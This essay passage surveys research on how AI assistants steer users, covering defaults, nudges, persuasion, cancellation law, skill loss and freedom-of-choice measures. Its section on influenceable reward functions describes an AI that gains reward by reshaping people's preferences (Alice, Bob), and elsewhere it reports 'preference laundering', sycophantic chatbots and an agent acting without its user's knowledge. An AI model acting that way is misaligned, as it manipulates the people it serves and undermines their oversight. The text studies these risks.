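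Continued use was also a poor guide to quality. The browser extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page for some of the people paid to use Bing, so the best ones came last. They rated Bing lower than other paid users did, but its market share fell by only 3.4 points, which could have been due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. Many people kept using Bing when it got worse, like the Swedish savers who stayed in their fund when it became riskier.

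Allcott and colleagues used the results to estimate a model much like the one for the electricity renewal. They found that switching took negligible effort, but that 34% of users were persistently inattentive. They then simulated different rules for browsers. If every browser came with Bing as the default, Bing's market share would rise by 39 percentage points, but users would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year each, because many would keep using a search engine they liked less. If browsers came with Bing and asked people to choose after they had used it for a while, Google's market share would fall by 15 percentage points and users would be about as well off as before.

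A delayed choice could also work for an AI assistant, but search is an easy case because people can judge a page of results within seconds. A household that has spent a year on one tariff could make a better-informed choice only if the assistant also showed it what it would have paid on the other.

### The same third, or a different third?

In the electricity example, 30% of households were inattentive. Over several years, it matters a great deal whether these are always the same households.

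Suppose that the variable tariff is the default. Of the 700 households that prefer the fixed tariff, 560 would gain more than the €20 that switching costs. In the first year, 30% of them, or 168, miss the renewal message and end up on the wrong tariff. Suppose also that the assistant remembers the choice of any household that switches. If each household has an independent 30% chance of missing the message each year, about 50 are still on the wrong tariff after the second renewal and about 15 after the third. If instead the same households never open the message, all 168 stay on the wrong tariff for as long as the default lasts.

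Both versions look the same in the first year, so a company that tested its default for one renewal could not tell which one applied. It would have to follow the same households through several renewals. The estimate for search engines, in which about a third of users never pay attention, suggests that many mistakes would go uncorrected. The share of inattentive customers could be lower for electricity tariffs, because the bills are large, and harder to ignore than browser settings.

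### After the steering stops

The best evidence on what remains once a nudge ends comes from letters about energy use. Opower, an American company, regularly sent millions of households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short Run and Long Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, found that people cut their use within days of each of the first few reports, then slipped back over the following months. These swings shrank as the reports continued.

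After two years, the reports stopped for a randomly chosen group of households. Their savings then faded much more slowly than they had between the early reports. The published version of *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* puts the loss at 10% to 20% a year. At that rate, half of the effect would remain after three to six and a half years.

One explanation is that people had formed new habits. Another is that they had changed their homes, for instance by buying a more efficient fridge or adding insulation. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations using 38 field experiments with such reports. When a household moves, the reports to that address stop and the residents take their habits with them, but many physical improvements stay behind. Half of the energy savings remained in the home after the original residents left, which suggests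 that at least half came from technology rather than habit.

A nudge can have a lasting effect without permanently changing how people think or behave if it gets them to take a single action that keeps having an effect on its own.

The effects of most nudges are less durable than these. *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (Mehic, 2026) pooled 140 effects from 42 publications on environmental nudges. The overall effect was *d* = 0.30, which would raise take-up from 50% to about 63%. It declined over time but remained statistically significant up to 60 days after the intervention. Beyond that, results varied more between studies.

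The earlier *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) was more pessimistic. It drew on about three million observations and found no evidence that the benefits continued once an intervention ended. Because it included only randomised trials, its result is harder to dismiss. Mehic's average is also close to the averages other reviews of nudges found before correcting for publication bias. Long follow-ups may also be a biased sample, because researchers have little reason to go back after six months to a nudge that did nothing in the first week. It seems reasonable to expect a typical environmental nudge to fade within months, and to treat the energy reports, which ran for two years before they stopped, as an exception.

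### How quickly an AI's arguments fade

When an assistant influences someone through arguments rather than a default, any lasting effect depends on what the person still believes later. Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed people for 5 to 10 months after a conversation, whereas earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion had stopped at one or two months.

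The experiments compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated a British policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it in a text chat for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed participants' ratings, relative to people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Immediate change in attitude |
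|---|---|
| Members of an online survey panel | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56 returned) | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The AI seems to have won mostly because it wrote more. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited it to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

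In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same policies again, and 2,782 replied. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The effect on behaviour faded too. In the fundraising experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Immediately after the conversation, the AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, and the professional canvassers raised it by 6.6. When participants got another £1 and the same choice about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

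The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but it is hard to see how this could have produced such a large decline. A more serious limitation is that most people had only one conversation, or a few on different topics, whereas users of a personal assistant may talk to it every day. The energy reports suggest that repetition can turn a brief reaction into a longer-lasting change, but nobody has tested whether this happens with AI persuasion.

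Persuasion that fades can still have lasting consequences if it leads to a long-term commitment. Suppose an assistant talks a household into a two-year variable tariff, or into letting the assistant sign all future contracts without asking. Months later, the household may have forgotten the arguments, but the contract or permission is still in force. A company could therefore influence people for years by persuading them once to accept a default and then relying on their inattention.

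### Teaching people instead of steering them

A company or government that wants people to keep choosing well without further influence could try to improve their skills. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, distinguish nudges from "boosts", which are meant to strengthen people's ability to make their own decisions. A boost might teach a simple rule or present information in a form that people already know how to use.

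In *Boosting vs. nudging sustainable energy consumption*, Paunov and Grüne-Yanoff compared the two approaches in a long-running randomised trial. According to KTH, the Swedish university where they worked, one group of students received boosts, another received nudges, and a third had to find out about saving energy by itself. For the boosts, the researchers put QR codes next to the microwave, shower and fridge. The codes linked to information such as how much less energy a microwave uses than an oven.

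In theory, boosts should last longer than nudges. Someone who has learned that microwaves use less energy can apply this in her next flat, where there are no QR codes, while a default stops affecting her once it no longer applies to her. But some of the energy reports' effect continued after the reports stopped, even though they were nudges, and people can forget a rule they seldom use. Letting an assistant make the decision every time would also give them less practice.

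The Bing experiment included something close to a boost. People who tried Bing for two weeks learned something about it that they could use the next time they chose a search engine, whether or not they kept using Bing. Asking a chatbot for a table is another example, because a user who has picked up the habit can use it with any assistant, including one instructed to promote a sponsored flight.

For the electricity contract, the assistant could teach households to multiply last year's consumption by each tariff's unit price, and to ask how high the variable price has gone in a bad winter. They could use these methods with any supplier, even after cancelling the assistant.

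The main weakness of boosts is that they require people to pay attention. KTH notes that a boost depends on motivation and good timing. The 168 households that never open the renewal message would not read a lesson about tariffs either, so boosts can replace persuasion more easily than they can replace defaults.

A company also has less reason to offer a boost than a nudge. A company that earns more from the variable tariff, for example, will find it harder to steer households next year if they have learned to compare tariffs.

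## Is it enough that people can undo the choice?

A company that steers its customers can point out that nothing is final. Anyone who dislikes the tariff that the assistant picked can leave it, so the customers who stay must accept it. This argument from reversibility is attractive because we could then judge a default by counting who leaves. But it makes four assumptions about the customers who stay:

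- They have noticed that there is something to leave.
- Leaving would cost them little.
- Leaving would give them back what they had before.
- The company's influence has not changed whether they want to leave.

If all of these conditions are met, staying with the default is good evidence that people accept it. Often, though, they haven't noticed it or haven't got round to changing it, like many of those who were still using Bing two months into the search-engine experiment.

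Even when staying with a default doesn't show that people accept it, being able to leave limits the harm from a mistake for those who notice it. Economists have a way to estimate the monetary value of this protection.

### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A government that preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, but it can't get the valley back after building. If it expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, building now prevents it from acting on what it learns. The benefits of building therefore have to exceed those of preservation by some margin, even if the government doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974),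 showing that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

The same reasoning applies to an electricity contract. Suppose a two-year contract saves a household €100, but there is a 30% chance that it will have to break the contract, perhaps because of a move, and lose €200. On average, the contract is worth 100 − 0.3 × 200, or €40. A monthly contract saves only €60 over the two years, but the household can end it for free. The monthly contract is better by €20, although an assistant that ranked contracts by advertised savings would put it second. The two-year contract is better only if the chance of breaking it is below 20%.

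This calculation leaves out what the household may learn later. Suppose it will know after three months whether it is going to move, and could still sign the longer contract for the remaining 21 months at the same rate. It saves €7.50 on the monthly contract in those three months. If it isn't moving, it then signs and saves another €87.50, for a total of €95. If it is moving, it stays on the monthly contract and, for simplicity, still saves €60 in total. The average saving is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60, or €84.50. Finding out about the move is therefore worth €24.50 to a household that waited and nothing to one that has already signed. Economists call this €24.50 the quasi-option value of waiting.

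Flexibility has no such value for people who never use it. A household that stays put for two years and never looks at its contract loses €40 by being on a monthly one. A company that makes the monthly contract the default therefore leaves some of its least attentive customers worse off, though it would do more harm by locking in people who are about to move.

### What can an agent take back?

A user can easily and fully reverse some of a personal agent's actions, for example by deleting a draft, moving a calendar entry back or restoring a setting. Undoing a purchase or a booking needs the seller's cooperation and may cost a fee. Even if an app lets the sender delete a message, the recipient may already have read it and acted on it. When Muse arranged a pickup without Matt Robb's knowledge, Robb could have apologised to the buyer, but he couldn't undo the buyer's wasted trip or make the buyer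 forget his address.

An agent can also do something irreversible through steps that each look harmless. Suppose it ends a household's electricity contract and then signs a new one. The household can withdraw from the new contract, but if the supplier no longer sells the old tariff, withdrawing leaves the household with neither contract.

It makes sense for agents to ask before they do anything irreversible and to act more freely otherwise. OpenAI's dots roughly follow this rule. Classifying actions correctly is difficult, since a reply to a message, as in Robb's case, can make a promise or give away an address. Asking about everything isn't a good solution, because someone who gets forty approval requests a day may stop reading them.

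An agent could also hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, so that the user can still cancel it. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, this delay is useful only if the user might learn something in the meantime, so it wouldn't help much with a message written at three in the morning.

### How does the law make it easier to leave?

Companies can make leaving hard without charging for it, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of doing with Prime. In documents that emerged before the trial, Amazon staff discussed the problem, and one comment called leading people into unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". If the allegation was right, the number of people who stayed subscribed was weak evidence of how many wanted Prime.

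In September 2025, Amazon settled the FTC's lawsuit over Prime by agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to make cancelling Prime similar to signing up, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). It also had to replace a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping" with a clear button for declining Prime. Amazon said it had already made these changes, in some cases years earlier.

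The FTC had also tried to make easy cancellation a general duty. Its 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule would have required subscription sellers to disclose their terms, get customers' informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, the month it was due to take effect. McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule* explains that the FTC had not carried out a required preliminary analysis. The decision brought back a 1973 rule that, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, covers only prenotification plans, such as book clubs that announce the next book and send it unless the member declines.

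In March 2026, the FTC restarted work on its click-to-cancel rule by asking for public comments, which did not put a new rule into effect. It has continued to bring cases under other laws, and roughly 30 states have enacted their own measures, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). New York City also adopted a rule, effective 1 October 2026, requiring subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026). How easily Americans can cancel a subscription therefore depends partly on where they live.

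The EU has a more uniform rule. Since 19 June 2026, businesses that sell to consumers through a website or app have had to include a function for withdrawing from the contract. The legal text, in Better Regulation's *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023), requires a prominent label such as "withdraw from contract here". The customer gives their name, identifies the contract and says where to send the confirmation, then presses a second button to confirm. Germany, which already required a cancellation button, proposed the idea, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*.

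This function is of limited use because the right to cancel usually lasts only 14 days. According to ECC-Net's *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026), the main exceptions are private pension insurance, which has a 30-day period, and cases where the seller fails to tell customers about the right, which can bring an extension of up to a year and two weeks. A household that notices an unwanted two-year contract in its second week can cancel it, but one that discovers the problem from a winter bill will usually be too late, even though it has better information by then.

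A personal agent could keep track of a deadline, find the cancel button and press it, so leaving would take almost no effort for people who would otherwise forget. A company that sells both the agent and the contract has less reason to build that feature.

### Do people lose skills while the AI helps?

Cancelling an assistant gets rid of the assistant, but it doesn't restore any skill that the user has lost in the meantime. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for such a loss in three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. (By persistence they mean not giving up.)

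In the first experiment, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The AI already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". After the 12th problem, the AI disappeared without warning, and participants faced three more problems alone. A comparison group did all 15 without AI. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The other two experiments used similar designs, one with fractions and one with reading comprehension.

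| Final three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could pass that test more easily if they had the AI. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap fell to 6 points. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

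How people used the AI seemed to affect how well they later worked without it. In the second experiment, 61% of participants said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems on their own and skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested to begin with.

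Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody tested the participants again later. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow. This effect might wear off by the next morning or build up over years of use. They cite a trial in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, while a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. They also connect their results to the worry that people will gradually lose influence over society.

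Even a modest loss of skill can make an assistant harder to leave. A household that has not compared tariffs for five years would need longer to do it than when it first signed up. In the renewal model, raising the cost of switching from €20 to €60 increased the share who stayed from 44% to 72%. An assistant could become harder to leave in this way even if the company never changed the cancellation page.

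### What if people no longer want to leave?

Using an AI can also change what people want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their answer. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

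Five minutes with an AI hardly changed the AI group's preferences overall, since about 68% had wanted an AI at the start. In the human group, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the groups afterwards therefore came from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. They also rated the stranger as less judgmental than they had expected.

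A longer study by Shi and colleagues, run with OpenAI, gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

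The researchers had randomly assigned the conversation topics, and the topic made a large difference. Among people who discussed personal matters, the share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Neither share changed much among people who discussed impersonal topics, so familiarity with ChatGPT alone is unlikely to explain the shift. However, some of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out, and they might have reacted differently. The study also measured what people said they would do, and some may still have phoned a friend when something went wrong.

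A preference can change without being corrupted. People who had asked for a human and got an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, much as some Google users discovered that they liked Bing. They may simply have learned something. A less comfortable explanation is that the AI's manner changed their preference. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer AI at the end, though this is only a correlation. Someone can learn accurately that a chatbot feels good to talk to without learning how relying on it will affect her friendships.

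Shi and colleagues propose that chatbots encourage users in emotional conversations to contact other people as well. A company that measures success by time spent in its app would have to accept users spending less time there.

### Training an AI on preferences that it can change

The problem gets harder when developers train an AI to satisfy people whose preferences it can influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises that satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, so she no longer wants to dismiss the assistant, even though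 she could at any time.

In the standard mathematical model of such training, an AI takes an action *a* and receives a reward *R*(*a*), and the function *R* never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable *θ* for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes *R*(*a*, *θ*), and the AI's actions can change *θ*. An AI that maximises satisfaction as the person feels it at each moment then tries to maximise:

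*R*(*a*₁, *θ*₁) + *R*(*a*₂, *θ*₂) + *R*(*a*₃, *θ*₃) + …

Suppose an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Showing them the first time scores −100, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing scores +100. Over three rounds the total is +100, which is better than leaving Bob alone. An AI that picks the highest-scoring option would therefore change Bob, even with no intention to manipulate him.

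The same thing could happen to a company that trains its assistant to minimise cancellations. The assistant would score equally well by finding a household a better tariff or by making its members stop caring about tariffs, so the company could no longer treat a low cancellation rate as independent evidence that customers were content.

An obvious remedy is to judge the AI by some other version of the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possibilities and found a problem with each:

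| Preferences that count | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Those at the end | The AI can ignore what people wanted before it influenced them |
| Those at the start | People can't change their minds |
| Those they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on them, and some bad influence remains |
| Those at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
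| Those at the next moment only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan ahead |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which set that is |
| All those the person might come to have, each of which must find the AI no worse than inaction | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

An AI that follows a person's starting preferences can make them miserable, even though this may look like the safest option. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI pushes him to become one. He finds he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

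These are toy examples, and they assume that we know exactly how each action changes a person. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their point, because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge. The mathematics also can't determine which influence is acceptable. If we replace the conspiracy theories with opera, the same numbers describe someone who acquires a taste for opera and is glad. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

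Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis and looked for a less cautious remedy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours models that adapt to individuals but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a standard which often recommends doing nothing has little practical use, since any system that people use will influence them. They would let an AI pursue people's well-being only within limits. For example, it should not create conflict between someone's short-term wants and deeper values, and a cap should limit how far it can shift what people want or believe.

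One of their limits, reflective endorsement, requires that people not regret the result. Kanwal and Tran measure regret by the preferences people have after the AI has influenced them. Alice's case would pass this test because she is content with how she eats. The cap on influence would therefore have to protect her, but Kanwal and Tran don't say how much change it should allow.

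## Is it enough that people have many options?

A nudge removes no options, so its defenders often answer complaints about lost freedom by listing what people could still choose. This defense works only if having many options gives people a lot of freedom. Economists have tried to measure freedom of choice, and a well-known result from 1990 shows what follows if we judge it only by the options available.

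### Counting the options

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), looked for a way to rank menus by how much freedom they offer, without considering how much anybody likes the options. They made three assumptions:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom. A commuter who can only take the nine o'clock train is as free as one who can only drive.
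- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

The only ranking that satisfies all of these harmless-sounding assumptions is one that simply counts the options. A commuter who has only the nine o'clock train and one who has only a car are equally free. If both also get a train at five past nine, then by the last assumption they are still equally free, so two nearly identical trains count for as much as a train and a car. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that any two menus of the same length rank equally. A longer menu always ranks higher than a shorter one, because two options beat one and adding the same options to both menus doesn't change which one ranks higher.

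The last assumption is the problem, because the later train is worth a lot to someone who would otherwise have to drive and very little to someone who already has the nine o'clock train. Pattanaik and Xu saw this themselves. According to *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), they gave the example of adding a red car to a menu that already has a blue one, and ten years later they proposed a ranking that takes account of how similar the options are. Someone then has to decide what counts as similar, and an electricity supplier with forty tariffs that differ by a few cents may want them counted as different.

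### Which options matter?

The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores how good they are. By this measure, a person who must choose between three things she finds bad, awful and gruesome has as much freedom as one who can choose between three things she finds good, excellent and superb. But Sen didn't think that only the best option mattered. Someone who is fasting could eat and someone who is starving could not, and this is an important difference even though neither eats.

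In a 1979 paper on the "preference for flexibility", David Kreps gave a practical reason to value options that people may never take. They don't yet know what they will want. He valued a menu by its best option in each possible situation, weighted by how likely that situation is. Suppose a commuter values the train at €10 and the car at €6 on an ordinary day, but one day in five she has heavy luggage and values the train at €2 and the car at €9. The train alone is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or €8.40 a day. Adding the car raises this to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9, or €9.80, while adding an identical second train instead would leave it at €8.40.

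Kreps's approach handles duplicates well, but it gives no value to an option that a person is certain never to want. By this measure, someone who would never join a trade union loses nothing if the government bans unions.

One way around this is to ask what other reasonable people might want. In *Notes on Effective Freedom* (1993), James Foster said that one menu offers more freedom than another if, by every relevant set of preferences, it contains something better than anything on the other menu. If there is only one relevant set of preferences, only the best option matters. With a wide enough variety of preferences, the approach can become a matter of counting options again.

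Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, count only the options that matter to somebody. To compare two menus, they pool them and count how many options from each would reduce freedom if removed from the pool. This method can rank menus in a circle. Imagine three slow buses, each of which would suit somebody, and a train that everyone prefers to all three. There is also a car and a bicycle, each of which is some people's first choice. The buses rank above the car and bicycle by three to two, and the car and bicycle rank above the train by two to one. But the train ranks above the buses by one to zero, since nobody needs a bus once there is a train. Puppe and Xu conclude that a good ranking probably needs more information, such as how much the options differ.

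In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe measure the diversity of a set of options by giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights of all the features that appear at least once. Suppose that travelling by rail and travelling by road each have a weight of 4, and that each option also has a peculiarity of its own with a weight of 1. Two trains score 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, while a train and a car score 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. This result is sensible, but only because the weights were chosen sensibly.

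The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that people need an adequate range of options, not the largest possible one. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagined a man trapped in a pit who can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat and sleep, and a woman on an island whose every choice is about surviving a wild animal that hunts her. Both make choices all day, but neither can shape a life. Raz also remarked that a choice between hundreds of identical houses is hardly a choice. By his standard, people lose little autonomy if they lack a third electricity tariff, and steering matters more when it affects which careers or friendships they consider.

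### Two tariffs on the menu, 1.57 in use

A menu can do well by any of these measures and still make little difference, because nearly everyone may end up with the same thing. To see whether this has happened, we can calculate an effective number of options from what people take. Ecologists use the same formula to describe how varied the species in a forest are. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of people who take each option, then:

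*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

effective number = 2^*H*

*H* is the entropy in bits, a measure of how hard it is to guess which option a randomly chosen person has. The effective number of options is 4 when four options are equally popular, and 1 when everybody takes the same one, no matter how many are available.

When the 1,000 households choose their own electricity tariffs, 70% take the fixed price and 30% the variable one, so the effective number is 1.84. In the switching model, making the fixed tariff the default changes the split to 83.2% and 16.8%, and the effective number falls to 1.57, even though the menu still has two tariffs.

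The difference can be much larger on a real menu. In 2016, 1% of new Swedish pension savers turned down the default fund. Even if they had spread themselves evenly over the hundreds of other funds, the effective number of funds would have been only about 1.1.

The effective number doesn't by itself show whether an outcome is good or bad. Assigning tariffs by coin toss would bring it to its maximum of 2, regardless of what households prefer. If the company makes the variable tariff the default, the split becomes 39.2% to 60.8% and the effective number rises to 1.95, higher than when households choose for themselves. But 308 households then have a tariff they don't prefer, compared with 132 under the fixed default.

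The measure is also easy to manipulate. If the company sold the fixed tariff under two names and its buyers split evenly between them, the effective number would rise from 1.84 to 2.99 even though, as with the two trains, nobody would have a new choice.

People may also make the same choice because they have learned something. Suppose the assistant correctly tells households that the variable price is likely to soar, and 900 of them decide they want the fixed one. The effective number drops to 1.38, lower than under the fixed default, but nobody has reason to complain. To tell good advice from steering, we need to know whether people's decisions got better, and a recent experiment measured this for some decisions.

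### Does AI advice make people choose alike?

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether a flattering chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, which included how much money to share with a stranger, how to divide $1,000 between savings and stocks, and how much tax an imaginary person owes.

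Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help, some after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. Even with the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the considerations it raised supported what people were already inclined to do. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that such a chatbot would drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

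Without AI, the average choices of the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by about a fifth. The table shows the effects of both chatbots in standard deviations.

| Change compared with no chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between people leaning opposite ways | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Size of errors, where there is a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
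| Confidence, where there is a right answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Confidence, where there is no right answer | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the evidence for most individual tasks was weak. It widened by an even marginally significant amount in only one task, about the price people would pay for coffee. The more flattering chatbot had no clear effect on the gap.

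The two sides most likely converged because the chatbot gave them information. They converged more when it stated more facts or raised more points against the participant's leaning. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those who used it less often. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect flattery and discount it. These patterns are only correlations, but the drop in errors is hard to explain if the chatbot merely made people conform.

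That drop comes from the seven tasks with a right answer. In the other 23, such as sharing money with a stranger, people's answers may have moved closer together because they thought of something they had overlooked, or because the chatbot persuaded everyone towards a middle position. Their confidence doesn't show which happened, because the more flattering chatbot made people even more confident in these tasks while giving them fewer facts. Its apparent improvement in accuracy was also no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences between tasks and participants.

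The experiment measured the gap between two group averages, not the variety of individual choices. The averages could move closer together while people within each group became more different from one another, so we can't convert the result into an effective number of options. Conlon and Schwardmann also warn that flattery may do more harm when it involves people's identities, such as in politics.

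### When everyone asks the same AI

It is clearly good when more people get a tax calculation right. Thinking alike is a bigger risk for a group looking for new ideas, and most of the evidence on AI and variety comes from writing and brainstorming.

AI use seems to make people's output slightly more alike. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer of 61 effects from 19 studies, which found a small effect that was stronger when the task limited what people could write about than when it was open-ended. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research with a much larger figure, in which each essay by a human added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as one by GPT-4. But that research compared people with an AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of writing with an AI's help, where people still contribute something of their own.

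*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that working with the same AI agent made individual pieces better and easier to produce, but the collection became less varied as more of the population used the agent. Using a mix of different agents and letting people work with the AI in smaller steps both helped preserve variety.

An assistant can make each person aware of more options while reducing the number available to everyone. A household that knows of two electricity suppliers may learn of three more by asking an assistant. But if a million households ask the same assistant and it names the same five suppliers each time, a sixth may go out of business. Asking individual customers whether the assistant broadened their choice would not reveal this, because each of them would know of more suppliers than before.

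Individuals don't have much reason to hold back from using AI ideas, either. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) points out that these ideas are attractive to the average writer, and cites modelling in which people substitute AI ideas for their own even though the group loses variety it needs. It suggests that groups protect variety by limiting contact between subgroups, so that they don't all settle on the same idea too early.

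AI can also add variety if it joins a group instead of replacing its members' ideas. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), people and Gemini 2.5 agents worked in human, AI or mixed groups, and the mixed groups had an advantage. Groups that combined Gemini 2.5 with GPT-5.1 gained a similar benefit but did less well overall than groups that included people. Part of the advantage seems to come from differences in how members think, and a population that relies on one assistant would lack those differences.

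### Should an AI try to keep people's options open?

Some researchers would train AI systems to protect what people are able to achieve, however varied their choices are. They build on a 2005 proposal by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who defined "empowerment" as how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next, measured in bits. An AI that increases a person's empowerment doesn't have to guess what that person wants, so it has less reason to do what Alice's assistant did and make people easier to please.

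Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a version that refers directly to goals. For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability *v* that she would reach it if she tried, given her limited attention and what other people are likely to do. Her power is then:

*W* = log₂ (*v*₁² + *v*₂² + *v*₃² + …)

Someone who can reach any of four goals for certain has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while one who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes at 50% each, has log₂ (4 × 0.25), or 0 bits. (Heitzig and Potham allow any exponent above 1 but consider 2 a natural choice.)

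This formula reflects inattention, which a count of the tariffs on the menu does not. In the switching model, households that want the default always get it, but only 56% of those that want the other tariff do. If we treat that share as a probability, each household has log₂ (1 + 0.56²), or 0.39 bits, whichever tariff is the default. Getting every household to make an active choice could raise this to 1 bit. The company can't use the formula to decide which default is better, though, because the result doesn't depend on how many households want each tariff.

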